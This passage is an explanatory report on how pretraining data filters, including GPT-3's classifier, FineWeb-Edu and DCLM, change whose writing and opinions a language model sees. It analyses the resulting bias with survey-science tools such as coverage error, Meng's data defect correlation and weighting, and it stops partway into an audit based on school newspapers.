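# How quality filters on pretraining data affect whose perspectives a language model represents

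## How web text is selected for training

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, which takes longer and costs more, the model learns to predict text across a corpus of trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. This produces a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant using sample answers and judgements about which of two answers is better.

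Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, and developers discard most of the web text they collect before training begins. Some of it is plainly worthless, such as spam, menus, gibberish and duplicate pages. Developers also use programs called quality filters to try to keep good writing over bad. People of different regions, trades and opinions write differently and about different things, so a filter can remove more of some groups' writing than others'. Whether that happens is a separate question from whether it affects the finished model's answers.

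Companies seldom publish their methods for selecting training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) calls these methods "closely guarded trade secrets". Outsiders learn about filtering largely from open projects such as FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from the company Hugging Face.

### The path of one page

Before a model can learn from a web page, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of pages, has to fetch it. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. Paris (2026) points out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Some developers also run their own crawls or buy them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with 245 billion raw pages, some from Common Crawl and some from commercial suppliers.

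The crawler saves the post as HTML, along with the menus, adverts and cookie notices around it, and an extraction program has to separate the post from the rest. The extraction method can affect how well a model performs. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of its pages. Penedo and colleagues trained one model on that version and another on text they extracted themselves, and the second model did clearly better on their tests.

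The next step is language identification. For an English corpus, a program estimates the probability that a page is in English and drops the page if the estimate is below a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.5 in *CuraWeb* (2026), 0.65 in FineWeb, and 0.99 in C4, a widely used corpus from 2019 that used a different tool. The usual tool is a fastText classifier, which was trained on Wikipedia and identifies languages from short sequences of letters, according to *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023). Its standard for English is therefore something like the English of an encyclopedia, so a post with many dialect spellings or words from a second language may score lower.

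Rule-based filters then remove text using simple counts. C4's rules, described in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), delete every line that lacks a final punctuation mark or has fewer than three words, and every page with fewer than five sentences. On one crawl, the punctuation rule removed about 30% of all tokens. Penedo and colleagues replaced it with a milder rule, which drops a page when no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and this removed 10%. They chose that threshold by comparing a better and a worse body of text on more than fifty such statistics and looking for values that were common only in the worse one. Other rules target style more directly. *FLUX* (2026) reports that a rule on lines with an ellipsis removed 708,916 pages from a sample of a single crawl.

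A word blocklist is a list of words whose presence removes a page. In C4, one listed word is enough, so if someone swears once at a bus company in a post, the whole post is removed. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* warns that such rules can easily block medical and legal pages. Some newer pipelines are less strict. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German-first model, describes a rule based on the proportion of profane words, so an isolated one does not remove a page. Developers also keep blocklists of web addresses, mainly to exclude spam and pornography.

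Removing duplicates takes out far more. Exact copies are easy to find because identical texts give identical fingerprints. To find near-copies, programs cut each page into overlapping runs of a few words and look for pages that share most of them. In *CuraWeb*, the exact step alone reduced 184.9 billion pages to 41.4 billion. Removing duplicates can also lower the quality of the text that remains. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across 96 snapshots, working back from the newest, up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots disappeared. They tested one old snapshot and found that a model trained on the surviving text performed worse than one trained on the removed text. The surviving text held more adverts and lists of keywords, presumably because decent pages had stayed online and their later copies were kept instead. They therefore chose to remove duplicates only within each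 snapshot, so a page that stays up for years can enter the corpus many times.

A small model called a quality classifier scores each remaining page, and the pages are then mixed with text from other sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives the amount of text lost over the whole sequence of steps.

| Step in *Olmo 3* | Share removed | Share of what |
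|---|---|---|
| Blocked web addresses | 0.9% | raw pages |
| Too short or too long | 40.4% | raw pages |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 22.1% | raw pages |
| Repetition within the page | 12.5% | raw pages |
| Pages emptied by removal of stock phrases and number-heavy lines | 2.8% | raw pages |
| Not English | 2.4% | raw pages |
| Too many doubtful sentences | 3.7% | raw pages |
| Exact copies | 67% | pages left by the rules |
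| Near-copies | 23% | pages left after exact copies |
| Repeated passages | 14% | bytes of text left |
| Lowest quality scores | 40% | each topic's remaining text |

The rules cut 252.6 billion pages to 38.7 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The totals in the body and the appendix differ slightly, so the shares are accurate to within about a percentage point. About 3.15 billion web pages contributed to the final training mix, or one in eighty of the raw pool, though the raw pool contained many duplicates.

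How much text each filter removes depends on the order in which the filters run, so the table's figure for the English filter is misleading on its own. The filter seems to remove almost nothing, but the Olmo team ran it late because it was their slowest, and earlier rules must have already removed most pages in other languages. When Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied an English filter of the same type to raw Common Crawl text in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, 28.2% of the tokens remained.

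Choosing how much text to take from each source is also a form of selection. In *Olmo 3*, web pages supply 76% of the training tokens, academic PDFs 14%, code 7%, and mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia the rest. The team changed the balance of topics within the web pages. They trained many tiny models on different blends, measured each on a set of test tasks, and used the results to work out which blend would do best. That blend had far more science and software in it than the web does. They then repeated the pages with the highest quality scores up to seven times.

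### How a quality classifier works

Every quality filter starts from a choice of what counts as good text. In many filters, that choice is a reference corpus, a body of text that a classifier learns to treat as the standard.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) describes the classifier used to filter GPT-3's training data. The classifier's good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of online books, and WebText, which consists of pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Its bad examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, which nobody had judged to be bad. The classifier therefore learned what distinguishes the curated sources from the average of the web, which favors people who write like those sources.

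The method is logistic regression on word counts. A program splits the page into words, assigns each word to a numbered slot, and counts the words in each slot. Word order plays no part. Training gives each slot a weight, positive if its words are commoner in the reference corpus and negative if they are commoner elsewhere. To score a page, the program adds up weights times counts, together with a constant, to get a total z, and turns z into a number between 0 and 1:

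score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two invented versions of the bus post show how writing style affects the score. The careful one reads, "The council withdrew the number 12 bus in March. Residents now walk two miles to the clinic." The casual one reads, "They scrapped the number 12 bus in March lol. Me and my mum gotta walk two miles to the clinic now." Both report the same event and the same hardship. The weights, also invented, are +0.8 for "council", +0.9 for "withdrew", +0.7 for "residents", −0.2 for "scrapped", −1.2 for "lol", −0.3 for "mum" and −0.7 for "gotta", with zero for everything else and for the constant. The careful version therefore has z = 2.4 and a score of 0.92, while the casual one has z = −2.4 and a score of 0.08. A real page has hundreds of words, so a single "lol" would not determine its score, but the weights of words used in a consistent style add up in the same way.

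GPT-3's filter had no fixed cut-off. For each page the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which gives mostly small values and now and then a large one, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), which rebuilt the method, describes it as a threshold that changes from page to page. With OpenAI's setting of 9 for the distribution's shape, the rule comes to this:

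chance of keeping a page = (2 − score)^(−9)

A page with a perfect score is always kept. A page that scores 0.5 has a 2.6% chance of being kept, and a page that scores zero has a 0.2% chance. The careful bus post would survive about 49 times in 100 and the casual one about 3 times in 1,000. Brown and colleagues added the random element so that some pages unlike the reference corpus would get through, but at this setting only a few did. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an open corpus, tried the same rule with its own similar classifier and found that a setting of 9 kept 6% of pages. It used a setting of 3 instead, which kept 24%.

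GPT-3's training mix further favored Wikipedia over Common Crawl. Filtering and deduplication had cut the Common Crawl text from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, and training used less than half of what remained. Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the training mix, and training went through it 3.4 times.

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb selected using a language model's ratings instead of a reference corpus. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, with points for each criterion a page met. They told it to focus on primary and middle school material because it might otherwise have favored technical papers. Running a large model on all 15 trillion tokens would have been too slow, so they trained a small one to predict Llama 3's ratings. In the small model, an existing program turns each page into a list of numbers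 representing its meaning, and a linear regression predicts the rating from those numbers. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the rated pages and used the other 50,000 to check it. They kept pages with a predicted rating of 3 or more, which totaled 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of FineWeb.

This filter would probably remove the bus post despite its careful wording, because a schoolchild would learn little from a local complaint. The filter also markedly changes the mix of subjects. In a comparison of samples, education, history, culture and politics took up more of FineWeb-Edu than of FineWeb, while business, law, entertainment, travel and property took up less.

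DCLM, an open project whose classifier many later corpora have borrowed, returned to contrasting good examples with ordinary web text, but chose very different good examples. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier as separating instruction-like text from web data. The good examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of AI-written exchanges for training assistants, and from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier is a fastText model, which gives each word a list of numbers, averages the lists over the page, and puts the average through the same kind of logistic formula as GPT-3's filter. It would probably score a page that explains why councils withdraw buses higher than one that only complains about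 it. The *Olmo 3* team trained a classifier on the same two sources plus two collections of conversations with chatbots, so language models wrote much of the text it treats as good.

Other developers have made different choices. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists ten quality or language filters from well-known models. One of them, for Meta's first LLaMA, used pages cited by Wikipedia as its reference corpus. Developers decide what counts as quality, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists that definition among the ways their values enter a model. The paper adds that many people whose web text goes into training do not know it is used this way.

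### Why developers filter

The argument for filtering is that it produces better test results from the same amount of computing. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each of several corpora. With FineWeb-Edu in place of FineWeb, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on the next best corpus needed about 300 billion. Sabolčec and colleagues report that filters like those behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM can match performance with as little as a tenth of the tokens. This saving is a strong argument for filtering because developers pay for every token of training.

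The case for quality filtering rests on particular tests. A filter that selects educational text ought to help with exam questions, and the FineWeb team acknowledge that they measured performance only on academic benchmarks. They also checked how well each model predicted text from various sources. The FineWeb-Edu model was better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the model trained on plain FineWeb was better on general web text, Reddit, and tweets in African American English. Aggressive filtering can hurt performance even by the usual measures, a finding for which Mohri and colleagues cite *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*.

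In their own experiments, they took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of many sizes on each for as long as it helped. Small models did better on the filtered text. From about 330 million parameters upwards, models trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample overtook all the others, even though the test measured how well a model predicted fairly clean text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of AI-written texts. For the whole of a 240-trillion-token archive, they estimate that using no filter becomes the best option at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about a million times what the largest Olmo 3 model used in pretraining. This evidence suggests that filtering is a way to save compute, which developers will have reason to do for a good while yet.

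### Three senses of representation

The perspectives in a corpus can refer to at least three things: who wrote the text, whom it is about, and what position it takes for or against a policy or claim. Lucy and colleagues study authorship through the "about" pages on which website owners describe themselves. Penedo and colleagues look at subject when they report that words such as "man" and "christian" are over-represented in FineWeb. They are counting mentions, and anyone can write a page that mentions Christians. A text about a group may also oppose that group's position, as when a hospital's press office writes about nurses and against their strike.

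A filter can change who writes the corpus, whom it describes, or which opinions it contains without changing the other two. Suppose 100 pages discuss people who lost their bus service to a cut. Residents wrote 50 and reporters wrote 50, and in each group 40 pages oppose the cut and 10 support it. A filter keeps all the reporters' pages but only one in ten of the residents', in equal proportion from both sides. The residents' retention rate, the share of their pages that the filter keeps, is 10%, and their part of the corpus falls from 50% to 9%. The pages still describe the same people, and opposition to the cut stays at 80%. If a blocklist instead removes 20 angry pages against the cut from each group, residents still write half the corpus, but opposition drops to 67%. If a blocklist contains a word for a minority, it removes pages about that minority that use the word, regardless of who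 wrote them or what they argue.

The share of pages opposing the cut stayed the same after the filter removed residents' pages only because residents and reporters happened to oppose it at the same rate. Survey statisticians call this sort of gap coverage error, and they would check whether the missing pages differed from the rest. If all 50 residents but only 30 of the 50 reporters had opposed the cut, the same filter would have lowered opposition from the same 80% to 64%.

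## Coverage error and weighting in survey science

Survey researchers have long had to describe populations using unrepresentative samples. They have worked out where the errors come from, how large an error a given gap in coverage produces, and when weighting can correct it. Much of this also applies to filtered web text.

### Total survey error and the 1936 poll

Survey researchers typically classify errors using the total survey error framework, which Robert Groves and co-authors set out in a widely used form in 2009. It starts from a target population, the people a survey is supposed to describe, and a sampling frame, the list or source from which researchers draw names. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, define the errors that can arise between the population and the final answers. Coverage error arises when the frame leaves out members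 of the population or includes people outside it. Sampling error is chance variation from asking only some of the people in the frame. Non-response error arises when the people who do not answer differ from those who do. Groves and co-authors also list adjustment error, which researchers introduce when they reweight answers to try to correct for the other errors (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, *TED-On*, 2019).

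These errors all concern who is in the data. The framework's other branch covers measurement errors, which occur when a question doesn't capture the idea the researchers had in mind, a respondent misremembers or lies, or a clerk miscodes the answer. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the others.

The textbook example is a poll that the American magazine *The Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 presidential election. It mailed about 10 million ballot cards, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers, and nearly 2.4 million came back. The headline of its final report, which the website History Matters reprints, was *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897*. Alf Landon, the Republican, lost heavily to the sitting president, Franklin Roosevelt. With minor candidates excluded, Roosevelt received 42.9% of the returned ballots and 62.5% of the votes in the election.

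*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes most of the poll's error to non-response. Most writers blame the sampling frame, arguing that people with telephones and cars during the Depression were well off and voted Republican. Lusinchi tested this with a Gallup poll from May 1937, in which interviewers had asked people how they voted, whether they owned a telephone or a car, and whether they had received and returned a *Digest* ballot. After weighting the answers to match known totals, he found that 53.9% of telephone and car owners had voted for Roosevelt. He estimated that Roosevelt would have had 56.6% if everyone on the mailing list had replied, so the list accounts for 5.9 points of the 19.6-point error and non-response for 13.7. About a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, against a fifth of Roosevelt's, and Lusinchi thinks anger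 at the government made Landon's supporters keener to reply.

The exact split between list error and non-response is uncertain. Peverill Squire, who used the same Gallup data in 1988 without weighting them, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to non-response. Only 764 people in the data had received a ballot, and Gallup's interviewers chose respondents to fill quotas, not at random. Both analyses nevertheless conclude that the magazine would have named the right winner if everyone had replied. A web corpus can also lose people at two stages, in the crawl and in the filters, and evidence about one stage is weak evidence about the other.

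### The same steps in pretraining

Puts and colleagues, at the Dutch and Spanish statistics offices, have adapted the framework to machine learning. Sen and colleagues have adapted it to digital traces, which are the posts, likes and other records people leave online. Together, the two adaptations suggest the following correspondence.

| Survey | Pretraining | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | The people or texts that the corpus should stand for | Developers and critics have different ones in mind |
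| Sampling frame | The pages the crawler fetched | Some people's pages are missing, while spam and copies are present |
| Sampling and response | The pages left after filtering and deduplication | Some groups' pages survive more often than others' |
| Weighting | Mixing proportions and repeated pages | The weights favor the wrong groups |
| Questions and coding | Labels for a page's author and stance, and tests put to the model | The labels or tests do not capture the opinion in question |

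Quality filters partly resemble survey non-response. Both remove units that were in the frame, possibly for reasons connected with what those units would have contributed, but with a filter the developer makes the choice rather than the respondent. Sen and colleagues describe a closer match, trace reduction error, which occurs when researchers delete posts they consider ineligible, for instance with a spam detector that also removes many genuine posts. They add that researchers can treat what remains after a selection step as a second sampling frame. On that view, the filtered corpus is the frame from which the model learns, and the filter's omissions are coverage error.

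To check a filter, someone has to label pages by author and stance, and at web scale a program usually does this. Sen and colleagues warn that such programs make more mistakes about some groups than others. Programs that infer gender from photographs, for example, have higher error rates for African Americans than for white Americans. If a program often misreads the stance of posts written in dialect, an audit can find a skew where none exists or miss a real one.

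Ordinary model testing does not reveal a coverage gap. Developers usually split one body of data into training and test sets, so both lack the same pages. Puts and colleagues point out that such a test shows only whether the model has learned the relationships in its own data, not whether they hold outside it.

### The size of the error

Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 pages about a plan to fund rural buses, each either for or against it. City dwellers, group A, wrote 8,000 of the pages, and 40% of those support the plan. Country people, group B, wrote 2,000, and 70% of those support it. Across the whole crawl, 46% of the pages support the plan.

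A filter keeps 12% of A's pages and 6% of B's, regardless of stance. That leaves 960 pages from A and 120 from B, so B's share falls from 20% to 11.1%. Of the 1,080 remaining pages, 468 support the plan, so measured support falls to 43.3%.

The standard formula for coverage error gives the same result:

bias of the covered mean = share not covered × (mean of covered − mean of not covered)

The filter dropped 89.2% of the pages. Of the pages it kept, 43.3% support the plan, compared with 46.3% of those it dropped. The bias is 0.892 × (43.3% − 46.3%), or −2.7 points. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) derive a version of this formula for machine learning in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, taking the difference among cases that share the same known features.

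The formula's second factor is zero when the kept and dropped pages express the same views, as in the earlier example where residents and reporters agreed about the bus cut. Because this factor varies from question to question, the error does too, and no single figure can describe a filter's bias on every opinion. If 10% of A and 90% of B supported another plan, true support would be 26% and the filtered corpus would give 18.9%, an error of more than seven points.

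Pretraining leaves out more than most official surveys do. FineWeb-Edu kept about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so the first factor in the formula, the share left out, is about 0.91. The bias is therefore almost as large as the difference between the kept text and the dropped text.

### Why a larger corpus does not cure selection

It is tempting to think that an error of this kind must fade in a corpus of billions of pages. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why it does not. Give each page a number R, which is 1 if the filter keeps the page and 0 if it does not, and a number Y, which is 1 if the page supports the plan and 0 if it opposes it. The mean of the kept pages is the average of R × Y over the whole crawl, divided by the average of R. The average of R is f, the share of pages kept. Subtracting the true mean of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided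 by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1−f)). The result is:

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of Y, which measures how divided the population is. The correlation between R and Y is ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. It is zero if the kept pages have the same average Y as the rest. The identity is exact however the pages are selected, provided the recorded values of Y are right.

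In the bus example, ρ is −0.019, the middle term is 2.87 and σ is 0.498, so the error, which is their product, is −2.7 points. None of these figures depends on the number of pages. If the crawl held 10 billion pages and the filter kept the same share of each group, the error would still be −2.7 points.

Random selection, by contrast, typically has a correlation with Y of about 1/√N in size, where N is the size of the population. This is 0.01 for 10,000 pages and 0.00001 for 10 billion. Chance could plausibly produce the filter's correlation of −0.019 in the small crawl, but in the large one it is nearly 2,000 times the typical size under random selection. Meng compares random sampling to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough if the soup is well stirred, however large the pot.

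A random sample of roughly f/(1−f) divided by ρ² pages would give an equally accurate estimate. For the large crawl, that is about 350 pages, although the filter kept 1.08 billion. Meng warns that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves", and someone who counted opinions in all the kept pages would wrongly report 43.3% support with almost no margin of error.

His own example comes from the 2016 American election. In a large survey, he estimated a data defect correlation of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

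Researchers could later check vaccination surveys against official records. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. In April it had been about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. A panel run by the polling firm Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses per round, but it recruited people by mail from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those without them. Its margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found a similar contrast in India. The Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was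 37 points too high on average, while a designed survey with 2,700 was 14 points too high.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the American Facebook survey, object in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that this criticism judges the survey by a purpose it was not designed for. They built it to detect changes quickly and to compare places, and a steady bias does little harm to either. To test this, they used the survey to rank the states by vaccination rate and asked how large a random sample would have to be to rank them equally well. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March 2021 and between 15,000 and 20,000 by the summer. They also note that the data defect correlation becomes hard to interpret when people misreport their own behavior.

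Their point is sound but depends on the bias being steady, and Bradley and colleagues found that the error had grown from a few points in January to 17 in May. By the same reasoning, a filtered corpus might still show which of two regions supports a policy more, even if it gives the wrong level of support for both. The comparison would fail if the filter treated supporters differently in the two regions. Meng stresses that the same data can be excellent for one purpose and useless for another.

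### How weighting works

Weighting counts some units more than others so that the sample matches the population. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, a guide to a software package from Meta, give the basic formula:

weighted mean = Σ(weight × value) / Σ(weight)

The methods differ in how they choose the weights. Inverse-probability weighting sets each unit's weight to 1 divided by its chance of ending up in the sample. In the bus example, a page from A has a 12% chance and gets a weight of 8.3, and a page from B has a 6% chance and gets 16.7. The weight is the number of pages in the crawl that each surviving page represents. Survey researchers seldom know the chances of inclusion, so they estimate them from traits such as age and education, often with logistic regression.

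Post-stratification works from the population's make-up. Researchers divide the population into strata, such as regions, and give each unit in a stratum this weight:

weight = stratum's share of the population / stratum's share of the sample

A's weight is 80% / 88.9%, or 0.9, and B's is 20% / 11.1%, or 1.8. B's weight is twice A's, as it was with inverse probabilities, so both methods give the same answer. Weighting gives 864 pages from A and 216 from B, and measured support returns to 46%.

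To post-stratify on several traits at once, researchers need to know the size of every combination, for instance how many forum posts country people wrote. Raking needs only the total for each trait. Suppose that 60% of the pages in the crawl are articles and 40% are forum posts, and that the filter's survivors look like this:

| Surviving pages | Articles | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 720 | 240 |
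| Group B | 60 | 60 |

The weights of 0.9 and 1.8 correct the groups but leave articles at 70% of the weighted total. Multiplying article weights by 0.857 and forum-post weights by 1.333 corrects the formats but lowers A to 78.1%. The program keeps adjusting the groups and then the formats until both totals are close enough. Raking matches each total separately, so it does not guarantee the right number of forum posts by country people. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raking weights to study a subgroup if fuller data exist.

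Unequal weights make an estimate less precise because it leans more heavily on a few units. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual measure of the loss, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ weight)² / Σ(weight²)

With weights of 0.9 and 1.8, the 1,080 surviving pages have an effective sample size of exactly 1,000, or about 93%, so removing the bias causes only a small loss of precision. But if the filter had kept only 2 of B's pages, those two would have to represent 2,000, each with a weight of 96, and the effective sample size would be 48 out of 962. Kish's formula is a rule of thumb because it assumes that the weights are unrelated to the opinions.

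GPT-3's filter keeps each page with a known probability, so inverse-probability weights would range from 1 for a page with a perfect score to 512 for a page with a score of zero.

### When weighting fails

Sarig and colleagues set out two assumptions that weighting relies on. Every kind of unit in the population must have some chance of entering the sample, and among units with the same recorded traits, that chance must not depend on their answers.

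Weighting by quality score requires every page to have some chance of being included. A fixed cut-off violates this assumption because it excludes every page below it, and weighting the remaining pages cannot restore what is missing. Researchers can still weight by a broader trait such as region, but then they have to assume that the opinions in a region's high-scoring pages match those in its low-scoring ones.

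That may well be false. Suppose the filter again keeps 120 of group B's pages, but this time mostly pages from local officials and businesses, whose prose is closer to an encyclopedia's. Only 50% of them support the bus plan, against 70% of all B's pages. Unweighted support is now 41.1%. The weights are still 0.9 and 1.8, because the number of pages from each group has not changed, and they raise the estimate only to 42%, below the true value of 46%.

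| | Unweighted | Weighted | True support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving B pages are typical of B | 43.3% | 46% | 46% |
| Surviving B pages are not typical of B | 41.1% | 42% | 46% |

Weighting gives country people's pages the right share of the corpus, but the people who wrote them are not representative of country people. Kish's effective sample size is still 1,000 because it measures how uneven the weights are, not bias. A developer who checked only the groups' shares and the effective sample size would think the problem was solved.

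Dividing B into officials and residents would help if someone had labeled the pages that way and enough residents' pages had survived filtering. Weighting needs to account for traits linked to both selection and opinion. The Facebook survey's weights accounted for age and gender but not education or race. Even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues found that the missing traits explain only part of the error.

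The *Literary Digest* also asked people on its 1936 cards how they had voted in 1932. Weighting the returns to match the 1932 result would have put Roosevelt ahead, but the estimate would still have been far off. Roosevelt's 1932 voters who replied to the poll evidently differed from those who didn't reply.

### How far the analogy holds

Puts and colleagues cite an objection that survey errors are hard to translate into machine learning, and they accept that it is basically right. In one respect, though, a filter is easier to study than a survey. A developer who has kept the rejected pages can read them, whereas a pollster cannot look up the opinions of people who never replied. In the second bus example, the filter rejected 1,880 of B's pages, and 71.3% of those support the plan. A researcher who read 200 of them, chosen at random, would get a figure close to that. Averaging it with the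 50% support among the pages that passed, weighted by the number of pages in each group, would give about 70%, the correct figure for B. Researchers can also run the same filter on new pages whose authors and opinions they already know. They can then measure the data defect correlation, which Meng shows nobody can estimate from the selected sample alone.

This advantage applies only to pages in the crawl. Researchers can recover the 46% support in the crawl by reading rejected pages, but they cannot learn from those pages how the figure would change if it included pages the crawler never fetched. That requires outside information, such as a list of websites from another source or a survey of who writes online. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey meant to describe North America that questions people only in the United States. Collecting more detail about those people would not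 make them representative of Canadians.

A corpus also differs from most surveys in that its units are documents rather than people. Sen and colleagues point out that a sample of posts gives frequent posters more influence, and that an account may belong to a company or an automated program. One campaigner could have written 500 of group B's 2,000 pages. People who never post about a topic contribute nothing, and Sen and colleagues treat them as effectively non-respondents. Page counts can also misstate a group's share of the training data, because models train on tokens. If A's surviving pages average 1,000 tokens and B's average 500, B supplies 11.1% of the pages but only 5.9% of the text.

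There is also no agreed target population. The calculations above treat the crawl as the target population, so B's proper share is 20%. If the target were the country's inhabitants, half of whom lived in the countryside, and each group's pages reflected its members' opinions, true support would be 55%. The unfiltered crawl would already be 9 points too low, and the filter would add only 2.7 points to the error. The required weights would be 0.56 for A and 4.5 for B, and the effective sample size would drop from 93% to 40% of the surviving pages. A developer might reply that the target is well-written, informative text, whoever wrote it. Pages that the filter correctly rejected as poor would then fall outside the target, and removing them would not be coverage error. The choice of target, which is not a statistical question, therefore determines whether there is coverage error and how large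 it is.

A language model predicts what comes next in a new text, given the words so far, rather than averaging the texts it was trained on. The statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished two questions about a machine that makes bolts: how many bolts in a given box are defective, and how often the machine produces a defective one. Puts and colleagues use his example to separate official statistics, which usually describe an existing population, from machine learning, where the goal is to predict unseen cases. The share of pages in a corpus that support a view is like the number of defective bolts in the box, because it describes a set that already exists.

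Those words can change which gaps matter. Gruber and colleagues show that a model trained only on selected cases learns the true chance of an outcome multiplied by a bias factor:

bias factor = chance of selection given the outcome and the context / chance of selection given the context

Suppose the context shows that a country person is writing. In the first bus example, the filter kept 6% of B's pages whatever their stance, so the factor is 1. An ideal model would predict support 70% of the time, even though B's share of the corpus had nearly halved. In the second example, the filter kept 4.3% of B's supporting pages and 6% of B's pages overall, so the factor is 0.71 and the model would predict support only 50% of the time. If the context doesn't show who is writing, the ideal model predicts from the overall mix, and B's smaller share affects its prediction in both examples.

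Real models learn imperfectly, particularly from text by small groups, and post-training changes their answers further. The answers also depend on how a developer selects them from the model's probabilities. A program that always takes the more likely answer would answer against the bus plan every time, whether support in the corpus was 46% or 43.3%. If a filter instead moved support from 51% to 49%, the program's answers would switch from always for the plan to always against it.

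## Audits of whose web pages filters keep

To measure a filter's effect on a group of people, researchers need to know who wrote the pages it scores, but few web pages include that information. Two studies used other sources that reveal something about the writers. One scored articles from school newspapers and looked up facts about each school and its neighborhood. The other scored websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. Both tested filters that compare a page with a reference corpus, so it also helps to know who wrote the reference texts.

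### Who writes the reference texts

GPT-3's filter learned from Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier research on the people behind these sources. Men are over-represented among Wikipedia's editors, rural people are under-represented, and a small number of editors write most of the text. Of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most, seven are American presidents, two are figures from Christianity and one is Queen Victoria. *News about Global North considered Truthful!* (2025) cites earlier work showing that people in richer countries often write Wikipedia's material on poorer countries.

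OpenAI did not identify the source of GPT-3's books, so Gururangan and colleagues looked at Books3, the Pile's book collection, which seems to come from copyrighted e-books that someone had shared online. Its most common authors are American and British, and many write romances, mysteries and children's stories. In 2016, 71% of Reddit users were male, 59% were between 18 and 29, and 43% called themselves liberal, compared with 19% conservative. Reddit users seldom write the pages they link to. In OpenWebText, an open copy of the collection of pages linked from Reddit, 1% of the websites supply 75% of the pages, and most of the content is mainstream news. In 2018, members of racial minorities made up 37% of the American population and held 17% of newsroom jobs.

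These figures are old, and they don't prove that a classifier favors similar authors, because its only input is text. In spelling, at least, Wikipedia is no more American than ordinary web corpora. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted words that have both an American and a British spelling. The American spelling had a 73% share in Wikipedia, 75% in C4 and 77% in RefinedWeb, the web corpus behind the Falcon models. A filter that favored Wikipedia's spelling would not make such corpora more American. A filter that favored the spelling in books might, since the American share was 87% in a corpus of self-published novels.

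Some newer filters have dropped these sources. Much of the text that DCLM's classifier treats as good is AI-generated, so it has no human author whose background anyone could describe.

### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier. They trained it on 80 million tokens each from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText as good examples, and 240 million tokens from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot as the contrast. The rebuilt classifier correctly classified 91.7% of new texts from the same sources.

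They then needed similar texts by people from different places, so they used school newspapers. The writers are all teenagers covering much the same topics, and every school has an address. The team found 2,483 American schools that used the same website template. They kept only high schools with at least 100 articles from 2010 to 2019, which left 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools, with at least one school in every state.

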